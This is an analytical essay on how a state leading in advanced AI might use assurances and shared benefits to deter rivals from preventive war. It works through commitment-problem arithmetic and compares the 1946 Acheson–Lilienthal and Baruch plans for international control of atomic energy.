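# Assurances and shared benefits as an AI leader's alternative to disarming its rivals

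## An AI leader, its rivals and the choice between disarming and reassuring them

When one state moves well ahead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the states behind it may fear what it will do with its advantage, and some may consider attacking while they still can. The leading state can offer assurances and shared benefits to make an attack look like the worse choice. An assurance is a promise not to harm or exploit the other side if it complies or stays at peace. Benefit-sharing means giving others part of the money, services, computing power or knowledge that advanced AI yields. Most of the theory comes from the field of international relations, and much of it is older than AI.

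The leader is the state, or the state together with its companies, that is ahead in developing advanced AI. A rival is a state that is behind and fears what the leader could do with its advantage. Writers on the subject nearly always treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though most of the reasoning would still apply if their positions were reversed.

### How far ahead a leader could get

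In the usual account of a runaway lead, AI systems help to build their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which better systems speed up research on algorithms and chips, and that research produces better systems. The loop could carry AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives this loop as one reason the United States might get such systems significantly before anyone else, since a small early lead could grow into a large one. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and factories, which would slow progress.

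Today's gap between the leading American and Chinese models is modest, though estimates of it differ. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. It used the results of 35 models on 16 sets of questions to estimate how able each model was and how hard each question was. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference seems to come from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%.

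Other 2026 estimates of the gap vary. Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today (2026), called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models. The Decoder still found Chinese models consistently behind in hacking skill, although CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking skill on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and December 2025 and stayed between four and 14 months throughout.

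A lead of seven or eight months seems a reasonable working estimate, though it may now be too high. At the current pace of AI progress, a lead of that size doesn't give the leader control over its rivals. It would matter much more inside the kind of loop that Rendall and colleagues describe.

### Why a rival might strike early

Rivals would fear a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest list some ways AI might give a state that much power, including new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations. They call the worst case, in which the holder threatens another country's survival, "trampling". They also think it quite possible that no such advantage can exist, because its holder would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a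 level it could bear.

A preventive war is an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A rival may start one despite poor prospects if it thinks waiting would leave it at the leader's mercy. Bargaining theory formalizes this comparison between fighting now and waiting. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the US research organization RAND, gives Japan in 1941 as an example of such desperation in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

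Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as preventive attacks, as well as missile strikes. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power lines and researchers. Some of these attacks are cheap and easy to deny, which makes them more tempting than open war and perhaps more likely.

Patell and Guest note that specialists differ widely on how likely any of this is. Mueller himself allows that Beijing may have no interest in stopping American progress. It could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering, spy on the results and then put the technology to better use. A government with that plan would be foolish to bomb the projects it was spying on.

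Private companies build the systems, but Patell and Guest argue that it still makes sense to speak of states, because the US government can buy what it needs and has already made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. The government may also draw the companies closer as the stakes rise. A rival may see a link between a company and its government whether or not one exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

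The companies complicate an offer, though. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American lab. If they do, they have less reason to fear the American government and less reason to trust its promises about what the lab's systems will do.

### An advantage that may be a fantasy

Political scientist James Fearon argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He says nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. To escape this vulnerability, an AI leader would need either a first strike that disarms its rival completely or a near-perfect defence.

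A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons at the same time. That takes thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. The rival could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or hide warheads in new places. A missile shield has a similar weakness, since a bomb can also arrive by sea or in smuggled cargo. Fearon notes that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, although it has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. A leader that grew enormously rich through AI would still face the same obstacle.

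This argument is strong, but it covers only states with well-protected nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that AI could help its owner take territory from a country that has none. He also accepts that a partial threat to nuclear forces could set off a dangerous arms race as the threatened side rebuilt its deterrent.

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect of AGI than on how close it is or what it will do. The collection's editors conclude from this that fear that a rival is about to launch a disarming strike with AI could prompt an attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that unjustified worries might make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

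Fearon and Mueller can both be right. Fearon gives nuclear-armed rivals a good reason not to panic, and a sensible AI leader would want them to believe his argument. Mueller accordingly advises the leader not to oversell AGI's military potential, but acknowledges that the US government has little influence on how AGI is perceived compared with companies that talk up the technology to attract investment.

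### Disarming, hardening, threatening, reassuring

An AI leader that fears its rivals could try to disarm them, either by destroying their AI projects and weapons or by forcing them to give these up. Fearon's argument counts against trying this on a nuclear rival, because the leader cannot be confident of destroying everything the rival could use to retaliate. Mueller warns that such attacks could cause a major war. An attempt would also confirm the rival's worst suspicions about what the leader wants.

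Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies. One, which he calls "protect and preempt", includes striking first. The rest of that strategy is what deterrence theorists call denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. The leader can harden its data centres, conceal them, actively defend them or build spares. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a promise, but the leader pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still look for the remaining weak points.

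Punishment, which Mueller calls "threaten and respond," relies on retaliation. It may cost less than defending everything, and the United States already pays for the armed forces it would need. It works badly against attacks that the leader cannot trace. Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects in return doesn't help much either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own projects to destroy better ones.

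Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a regime of mutual threats, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence would disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by physical strikes as a last resort. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the regime would be stable only if each side could see into the other's projects and had the means to sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hardening data centres under Mueller's first strategy brings that situation nearer.

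*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a "Rideout" strategy that borrows from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. It would try neither to win the race nor to slow it. It would aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open. A country that expects to survive falling behind temporarily has less reason to strike first, so adopting the strategy would probably calm a rival too.

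Mueller's remaining strategy, "reassure and reward", tries to make peace more attractive to the rival, since a state attacks when war looks better than peace. His examples include joint development between American and Chinese firms, openness about what the leader is building, and even deliberately leaving American AI facilities exposed to attack, as a kind of hostage. He calls the hope of winning China over this way ambitious at present and thinks the approach is more promising with other countries. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr is more willing to build on this approach and offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

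Patell and Guest argue that an AI leader would be acting for its own sake in reassuring a rival and sharing benefits with it, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even for the winner. This is their answer to the objection that such a policy rewards an adversary for being dangerous. During the Cold War, the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability, giving up some capacity to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. A harder problem is that the strategies conflict. Technology that the leader shares to calm a rival can also make the rival better at attacking, and a leader cannot fully protect its data centres while also leaving them open to attack as a way to reassure its rival.

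### What an offer has to settle

A leader that chooses to reassure its rivals has several options. A modest one is to promise not to use its AI systems to threaten a rival's survival. It can also share benefits, or sign an access agreement, which lets another state use AI systems or chips on stated conditions. The most far-reaching option is internationalization, which places a technology under the ownership or management of an international body, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

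The leader must also give the rival a reason to believe its offer. A commitment is credible when others expect the promiser to keep it, because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. Mueller observes that people can doubt rewards just as they can doubt threats, since a government can abandon a peace agreement or cut off trade, and its good intentions can turn bad. He expects rewards to work best when they flow continuously and stop if the other side misbehaves. However, that arrangement disciplines the rival and doesn't address the rival's worry about the leader.

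The other side or a third party then has to verify compliance. This is harder for AI than for missiles because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may learn secrets.

Finally, the leader must decide when to make the offer. If it does so before it has pulled far ahead, the rival can still punish a breach, but neither side knows quite what it is bargaining over. If the leader waits until its advantage is plain, the rival will know what it needs protection from, but may already have decided that it is too dangerous to wait.

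## How much must be promised, and why the promise is doubted

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a peaceful division that would leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does and may exaggerate them to get a better deal, which makes it hard to find terms both would accept. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war but no court or police force above them can hold one of them to it later.

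*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem. Openness can clear up a misunderstanding about strength or resolve, but it does much less for a commitment problem, which could remain even if two governments understood each other perfectly.

In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would gladly accept the promise. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He gives the war over Kuwait as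 an example. The United States had no reason to think that Iraq would invade America, but an Iraq that controlled much of the region's oil could have driven a hard bargain with the countries that needed the oil.

### The commitment problem in numbers

A small example makes the problem easier to see. All its numbers are illustrations, and none is an estimate of anything about AI.

Suppose a leader and its rival are dividing a prize, such as territory, trade or influence, that yields 1 a year forever. Both value next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

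If the leader and its rival go to war now, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize of 10, and each loses 1 from the fighting. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Together they expect 8 from war, whereas peace would leave them 10 to divide. Any peaceful split that gives the rival between 4 and 6 is at least as good as war for both.

Now suppose that AI is about to make the leader much stronger. From next year, the rival's chance of winning a war will be only 0.1, and a war will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it. The leader can then keep the entire prize, because the rival would gain nothing by fighting. Before the shift, the leader can hand over at most this year's yield, which is 1. The rival can therefore count on at most 1 if it waits but expects 4 if it attacks now, so it attacks.

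A promise of 0.4 a year would prevent this war if the rival could rely on it. The payments would be worth 4 to the rival, as much as it expects from fighting, and the leader would keep 6, more than the 4 it expects from fighting. But once the leader is stronger, it can gain 4 by stopping the payments, and the rival can foresee this. Paying more at the start helps only a little. Even if the leader handed over all of the first year's yield, it would still owe about 0.33 a year afterwards to match what the rival could get from war.

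In this example the leader dictates the terms after the shift, as in Fearon's model. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) makes the weaker assumption that a state will never settle for less than it could get by fighting. After the shift, the leader could expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a war, so the rival cannot believe a promise of more than the remaining 2. Those 2 are worth 1.8 today, and the first year's yield brings the total to 2.8. This is a good deal more than the 1 the rival gets when the leader dictates the terms, but less than the 4 it expects from attacking now, so it still attacks.

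Powell generalizes this into a rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace creates. The surplus here is 2, because the prize is worth 10 and the two sides expect 8 between them from war. The leader's prospects in a war rise from 4 today to 8 next year, which is worth 7.2 today, so the shift is 3.2, more than any believable offer can cover.

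Fearon points out that the rival has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year whenever the leader demanded too much, it would keep its bargaining power and wouldn't need to fight now. But by then the rival would probably lose a war, so the leader has little reason to believe the threat.

### What would make the rival wait

The rival attacks in this example because its prospects fall so steeply and war does it fairly little damage. If its chance of winning fell only to about 43%, it could expect about 3.3 from a war next year. That would be worth 3 today and, together with the first year's yield, would make waiting as good as fighting. Even if its prospects fell as steeply as before, war damage of 4 instead of 1 would leave the rival expecting only 1 from attacking, no more than it can get by waiting. Both changes bring the example closer to the position of a nuclear-armed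 rival, if Fearon is right that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

There are few close historical parallels. Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts in power are exceedingly rare. But the historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If both are right, governments must have gone to war over shifts that came from something other than economic growth or were smaller than they feared. Neither possibility should reassure an AI leader much, because its rivals will be judging a shift that hasn't happened yet.

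People often overcome distrust by dealing with each other repeatedly, because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show where this fails. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of retaliation doesn't protect either of them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A rival facing a decisive strategic advantage would be in much the same position.

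Fearon argues that a rising state can solve this problem by giving away some of the things that make it strong, which reduces the shift in power, provided that it can transfer them reliably. In the example, the leader could hand over the first year's yield and enough of its strength to keep the rival's chance of winning at 43%. It would then keep 6 in total instead of the 4 it expects from war. For an AI leader, this is an argument for sharing the technology as well as the profits, because a capability that the rival has already built into its own forces is much harder to take back than payments are to stop.

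### More power and a different government

Patell and Guest study a narrower promise than the one in the example. Their leader promises only not to trample its rival, without offering it a share of anything. Whether it keeps this promise depends partly on what kind of government it has. An aggressive government would gain from trampling the rival and a restrained one would not, but the rival cannot tell which it faces. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on this difference, because in his model any leader would take advantage of its new strength.

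The promise binds an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what that government would gain by doing so. In the running example, the leader gains 4 by stopping its payments, so the penalty must be at least 4. A leader can attach a penalty by, for example, staking its reputation or some collateral. Patell and Guest give two reasons why this is especially hard when the promise concerns advanced AI.

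They call one of them the power shift problem. The leader makes the promise while it is still fairly weak, but the promise has to hold after AI has made it far stronger, when the penalty for breaking it may have become trivial. If AI makes the prize in the example ten times as valuable, the rival's 40% is worth 40, and a penalty fixed at 4 no longer gives the leader much reason to hand it over. Losing other states' goodwill may also matter less, because a state that can dominate the others needs them less.

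The same change of power makes the leader's past behaviour a poor guide to what it will do next. A government may have treated its neighbours well for decades because they could push back, in which case its record is little evidence of how it would treat them if they couldn't. It may instead have behaved well because it wanted to, but a rival can't easily tell which.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change between making a promise and gaining the advantage. A government that made the promise sincerely may be out of office by then, or the same people may stay in office and change their minds. Patell and Guest mention the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. No official has ever held power on the scale of a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody can point to a record of using it well. A rival may therefore expect even a benign government to become more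 aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

### How much risk a rival can accept

The rival can hold back without being certain that the leader will keep its word. Patell and Guest compare the rival's expected losses from attacking and from waiting, both measured against a peace valued at 0. If the rival attacks, it loses c, the loss from war. If it waits, it loses V if the leader exploits its advantage and subjugates it, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of exploitation is p, the expected loss from waiting is p × V. The rival holds back only if this is no greater than c, so p must be at most c/V.

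Suppose a rival would lose 2 units from war and 10 from subjugation. The threshold is 2/10, or 20%. The rival will wait if it puts the risk of exploitation at 15%, and attack if it puts the risk at 25%.

A change of government adds to this risk only if the new government would gain more from a breach than it would lose from the penalty. Patell and Guest's formula treats any turn towards aggression as if it led to a breach, but their result on penalties implies that this is too pessimistic. Suppose that the penalty is 5. An aggressive new government that stood to gain 4 from a breach would keep the promise, while one that stood to gain 8 would break it. A leader cannot choose all its successors, but it may be able to set a penalty large enough to restrain most of them.

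The threshold also depends on how the rival can attack. If a cyberattack would stop the leader as surely as a war but cause the rival a loss of only 0.2, the threshold would fall from 20% to 2%. If the cyberattack had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would be 4%, because the rival would take the same loss for an attack that might leave it in as much danger as before. Assurances might therefore be enough to prevent open war but not sabotage. A leader would have to be remarkably trustworthy to persuade a frightened rival that the risk was under 4%.

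In their calculation, Patell and Guest generously assume that peace under a restrained leader involves no loss for the rival. Fearon's model suggests that it could, because even a leader with no wish to destroy its rival could use its new strength to demand much better terms for itself. If those terms mean a loss of 1 for the rival, it has less to lose by fighting, and the threshold drops from 20% to about 11%.

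Sharing benefits has the opposite effect. Suppose the rival receives benefits worth 1 for as long as the leader keeps its promise. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 to the rival, which is at least as good as losing 2 in a war if p is no more than 3/11, or about 27%. A promise of survival therefore works better with a share of the benefits than alone. The effect isn't very large, though, and a larger share gives the leader more to gain by cutting it off, so a generous offer may need a larger penalty for breaking it than a modest one.

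### How doubt helps the leader

Patell and Guest think an AI leader's rivals will probably have doubts about the threat it poses. They may question whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether an American government would want to use it against them. Each doubt reduces the risk that a rival sees in waiting.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the rival sees a 30% chance that the advantage will arrive and a 50% chance that the leader will abuse it if it does. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. This is below the 20% threshold, so the rival waits, even though it thinks the leader is as likely as not to abuse the advantage. If the rival were certain that the advantage would arrive, the risk would be 50% and it would attack.

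The rival may also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, because the rival will eventually either catch up in AI or gain some other kind of strength. Patell and Guest observe that the promise then has to last only until the strategic situation changes, which is much easier to ask of a government than a permanent commitment.

This is probably the best reason to think that assurances could work, but it has limits. Governments responsible for national survival may lean towards the worst case, and a rival that knows little about the leader's plans might put the chance of abuse at 80% instead of 50%. That alone would raise the overall risk in the example to 24%.

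Learning more about the other side doesn't always lead to peace either. Powell discusses Britain's changing view of Hitler in the 1930s. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan of the British Foreign Office thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to conclusions. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Britain had become more willing to fight because it was more certain whom it was dealing with. An AI leader that opens its plans to its rivals will calm them only if the plans are reassuring.

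### The objection from survival

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more doubtful about commitments. They argue that states should not race to superintelligence, because the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. They think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. A state could in principle escape by making a promise that it would lose a lot by breaking, but Katzke and Futerman believe no realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when its survival is at stake.

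They assert this without deriving it, and it's easy to see its appeal. If survival outweighed everything else, V in Patell and Guest's formula would be infinite and the threshold would be zero, so the rival would attack if it saw any chance of subjugation. No promise could reduce the risk to zero.

But an attack can also endanger the rival's survival. Suppose the rival cares only about survival and a preventive war carries a 10% chance of destroying it. The cost of war, c, is then 10% of V, so the threshold, c/V, is 10% however large V is. The rival should wait if trusting the leader is no more dangerous than attacking it. High stakes alone therefore don't make a promise useless, because they raise the expected loss from attacking as well as from trusting.

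Katzke and Futerman reason similarly elsewhere in the paper. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of disastrously losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. They treat the two outcomes as equally bad and expect the United States to build the superintelligence. A believable Chinese assurance that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse that prediction, even though the United States would still be weighing one threat to its survival against another.

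They also accept less than certainty in verification, arguing that imperfect checks would be enough because each state needs only sufficient confidence that the other is holding back. An imperfect assurance seems able to add to that confidence too, but they have one good reason to treat the two differently. Under their proposal, states would check that nobody was building a superintelligence, so they could detect a breach before anyone had gained a decisive advantage. The promise that Patell and Guest have in mind would be tested mainly after the leader has that advantage, when discovering a breach may be of little use to the victim.

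Katzke and Futerman's objection is stronger if the rival thinks it can attack safely. They suggest that the rival might hope to keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. If it puts the risk of national destruction from such an attack at 1%, and still cares only about survival, the threshold falls to 1% and an assurance would have to be almost perfect. A leader's ability to retaliate therefore helps even a policy of reassurance, because it makes attacking look riskier compared with waiting.

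Patell and Guest concede much of the objection in the hardest case, where the rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and will want to trample it. They expect their measures to fall short of complete reassurance there, but they reply that real rivals are unlikely to be so sure. This seems right, and it makes Katzke and Futerman's claim too sweeping, but it doesn't show that any particular promise would work. In the 15% example, the rival waits without any promise from the leader, because it doubts that the advantage will arrive.

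The promise becomes necessary as those doubts fade. If new AI systems raised the chance that the advantage would arrive from 30% to 60%, the overall risk would double to 30% and the rival would attack. To lower the risk to 20%, the leader would have to persuade the rival that the chance of abuse was no more than one in three. It would have to do this just as its growing power made ordinary penalties less of a restraint.

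## Offering joint control: the atomic energy plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority had taken over the mines and factories needed to make them and the system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered surrendering it. The Soviet Union, the rival whose consent mattered most, refused, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

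American officials had considered smaller offers first. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted substantial concessions in return for any atomic information, such as more liberal government inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and proposed a "covenant" under which the Soviets would refrain from atomic development, while the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. This combined an assurance with benefit-sharing and did not require international ownership. Two months later Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime research, drafted a plan in stages. Countries would first exchange scientific information, then accept inspection, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

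Bush had reason to think the monopoly was worth trading. In 1944 he and the chemist James Conant expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, so the Americans needed a detailed proposal to put before it.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

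Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the bomb project. Their work is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started with the idea most people had thought of first, a treaty banning atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors. After about seven weeks of study, they unanimously rejected it.

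The basic difficulty for the 1946 plans was that peaceful atomic energy and bomb-making share most of the same steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium. If a government may run such reactors, inspectors have to work out what it intends to do with the plutonium, and its word is the only assurance that the plutonium will stay out of bombs.

The inspectors would also have to be numerous and very well informed. By one estimate, a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need 300. The inspectors would have to check individual workers as well as instruments and accounts, and follow the movements of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job. They also thought that an agency that did no research would soon fall behind the technology, because its inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on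 a principle they didn't know about.

Even so, the consultants considered the political problem worse than the technical one. A government that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, and every quarrel over an inspector's visit would add to the suspicion. As long as each country ran its own dangerous plants, fear of the others could be enough to make it break the treaty, even if it had signed in good faith.

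### What the authority would own

The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Only an international Atomic Development Authority could mine uranium, run enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, or do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do other atomic work under licence.

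This division was workable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield bomb material too, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if someone could get atomic energy from clay or iron. But rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, so the authority could concentrate its surveys on a limited number of places.

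Ownership would also make cheating easier to recognize. Under the authority's monopoly, anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, so other governments could respond without waiting for proof of a bomb. If there were instead a ban with inspection, an inspector who found a mine would have to find out where the ore was going. A government might still hide a mine from the authority, but the consultants judged that it could hardly hide a whole programme from the mine to the bomb, because too many steps were large and unusual.

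The authority's engineers would do much of the inspecting while doing other work, such as prospecting or advising a power station on its reactor. They would have no automatic right to enter every suspicious building. The consultants suggested that the authority could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to let the engineers in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many unanswered questions. It looks like a weak point, because a government with something to hide could refuse, though its refusal would at least warn everyone else.

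The plan also shared the benefits of atomic energy. The authority would lease fuel to national power stations and research laboratories after "denaturing" it, or mixing in material that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a state would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one diverted power reactor into a few weapons. They also expected about half of all atomic power to come from the authority's own plants, as a by-product of making fuel for the others.

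Denaturing was less reliable than the consultants hoped. Within two weeks of the report's publication, public questions led the government to convene scientists from the bomb project to assess denaturing (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it is technically impossible. That seems too sweeping for uranium, since most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but there is no equally effective way to denature plutonium. The line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore less reliable than it looked, though the consultants expected the authority to keep revising it.

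### A plant on every side

An authority that owned all the plants would still have to put them in some country's territory. In 1946 the important ones were all in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that other countries could therefore rely for their security only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

The consultants' remedy was to spread the authority's mines, plants and stockpiles around the world to keep a "strategic balance". They expected United Nations guards to be little more than a token, since guards could not defend a plant against the host country's army. The spread itself would deter seizure, because if one government took the plants on its soil, its rivals could use similar plants on theirs to begin making bombs too. The authority would also keep stockpiles small and choose plant designs that were hard to convert.

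Once the plants are in place, this part of the scheme does not rely on anyone's good faith. The leader cannot take back its promise to share, because the rival has the plants within reach. This is a physical version of the transfer of strength that Fearon recommends to a rising state. But the rival gets this protection only after the plants are built, which would take years.

### Baruch's punishments and Gromyko's ban

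President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American offer at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority, its monopoly of dangerous work and the wide distribution of plants. It added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, a subject the consultants had said little about. The offences included possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence.

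Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a punishment. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to develop atomic weapons. He argued there would be no time for long debates, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Zaidi and Dafoe find Baruch's version more hawkish and friendlier to business, and say it moved mining and refining from the authority to private industry. Baruch's speech is vaguer on this point. He wanted the authority to bring uranium supplies "under its dominion" but left the form of control to depend on local conditions. He was much clearer that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system of control was in effect and the punishments for violations were settled.

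The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would pass laws against violations within six months, according to a press summary in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Two committees under the Security Council would then deal with compliance and the exchange of information, and the permanent members would keep their veto.

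American critics took this to mean that each government would police only itself. Gromyko denied it at the end of July, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions on a violator, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He also called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated and said that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations. His answer didn't help much, because the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions against itself and each government doubted that the other would cooperate.

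### Who would be exposed, and for how long

The Americans wanted controls first and disarmament later, and the Soviets wanted a ban first and controls later. Each proposal left the other government with the larger risk at the beginning. The table sets out the risks at each stage, using the consultants' and Baruch's estimates where these exist.

| Stage | Who is exposed, and for how long | What a cheat could gain |
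|---|---|---|
| **American order:** talks and first disclosures | The United States, slightly, from the first meetings | A rival could take up to a year off a five-year bomb programme |
| Survey and control of uranium | The Soviet Union, for an unstated period in which America keeps its bombs | The United States could leave with knowledge of Soviet resources; the Soviet Union could hide a mine |
| New plants abroad | Both, for several years | A state could seize a plant and have a bomb in about 12 months |
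| American bombs given up | All countries, permanently | A state that had prepared in secret could get a bomb some months before the others |
| **Soviet order:** ban and destruction of bombs | The United States, within three months | The United States could hide bombs; the Soviet Union could continue its secret programme |
| National laws and control committees | Every country that obeys the ban, permanently | A great power could veto its own punishment |

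Under the sequence of steps the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have been exposed the longest, because it would have opened its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States still had bombs and could make more. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan didn't oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work. The consultants assured American readers that their country would still be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any point in the transition. This assurance was meant to win support at home, but a Soviet official could have read it as a warning.

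Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans would give up little in the first stages and could abandon the process with little loss. They attribute this veto to Baruch's version of the plan, but most of it was already in the consultants' design, which made control of raw materials the authority's first job and left the date of American disarmament open.

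Baruch's punishments did not correct this, because they applied to states that broke the new system's rules, and the American bombs would have been legal until the system was fully effective. If Washington had decided after five years that the controls were still inadequate, it would have broken no rule and so faced no penalty. In Patell and Guest's terms, the plan penalized cheating by the rival but not delay by the leader.

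The Soviet order of steps would have exposed the United States sooner. According to *international control*, a US Department of Energy history page hosted by OSTI, American officials believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe while the United States was rapidly demobilizing. They saw the bomb as the counterweight and refused to give it up without adequate controls. If the United States had given up its bombs and the Soviets had kept a secret programme going, the Soviets could have become the only country with bombs a few years later.

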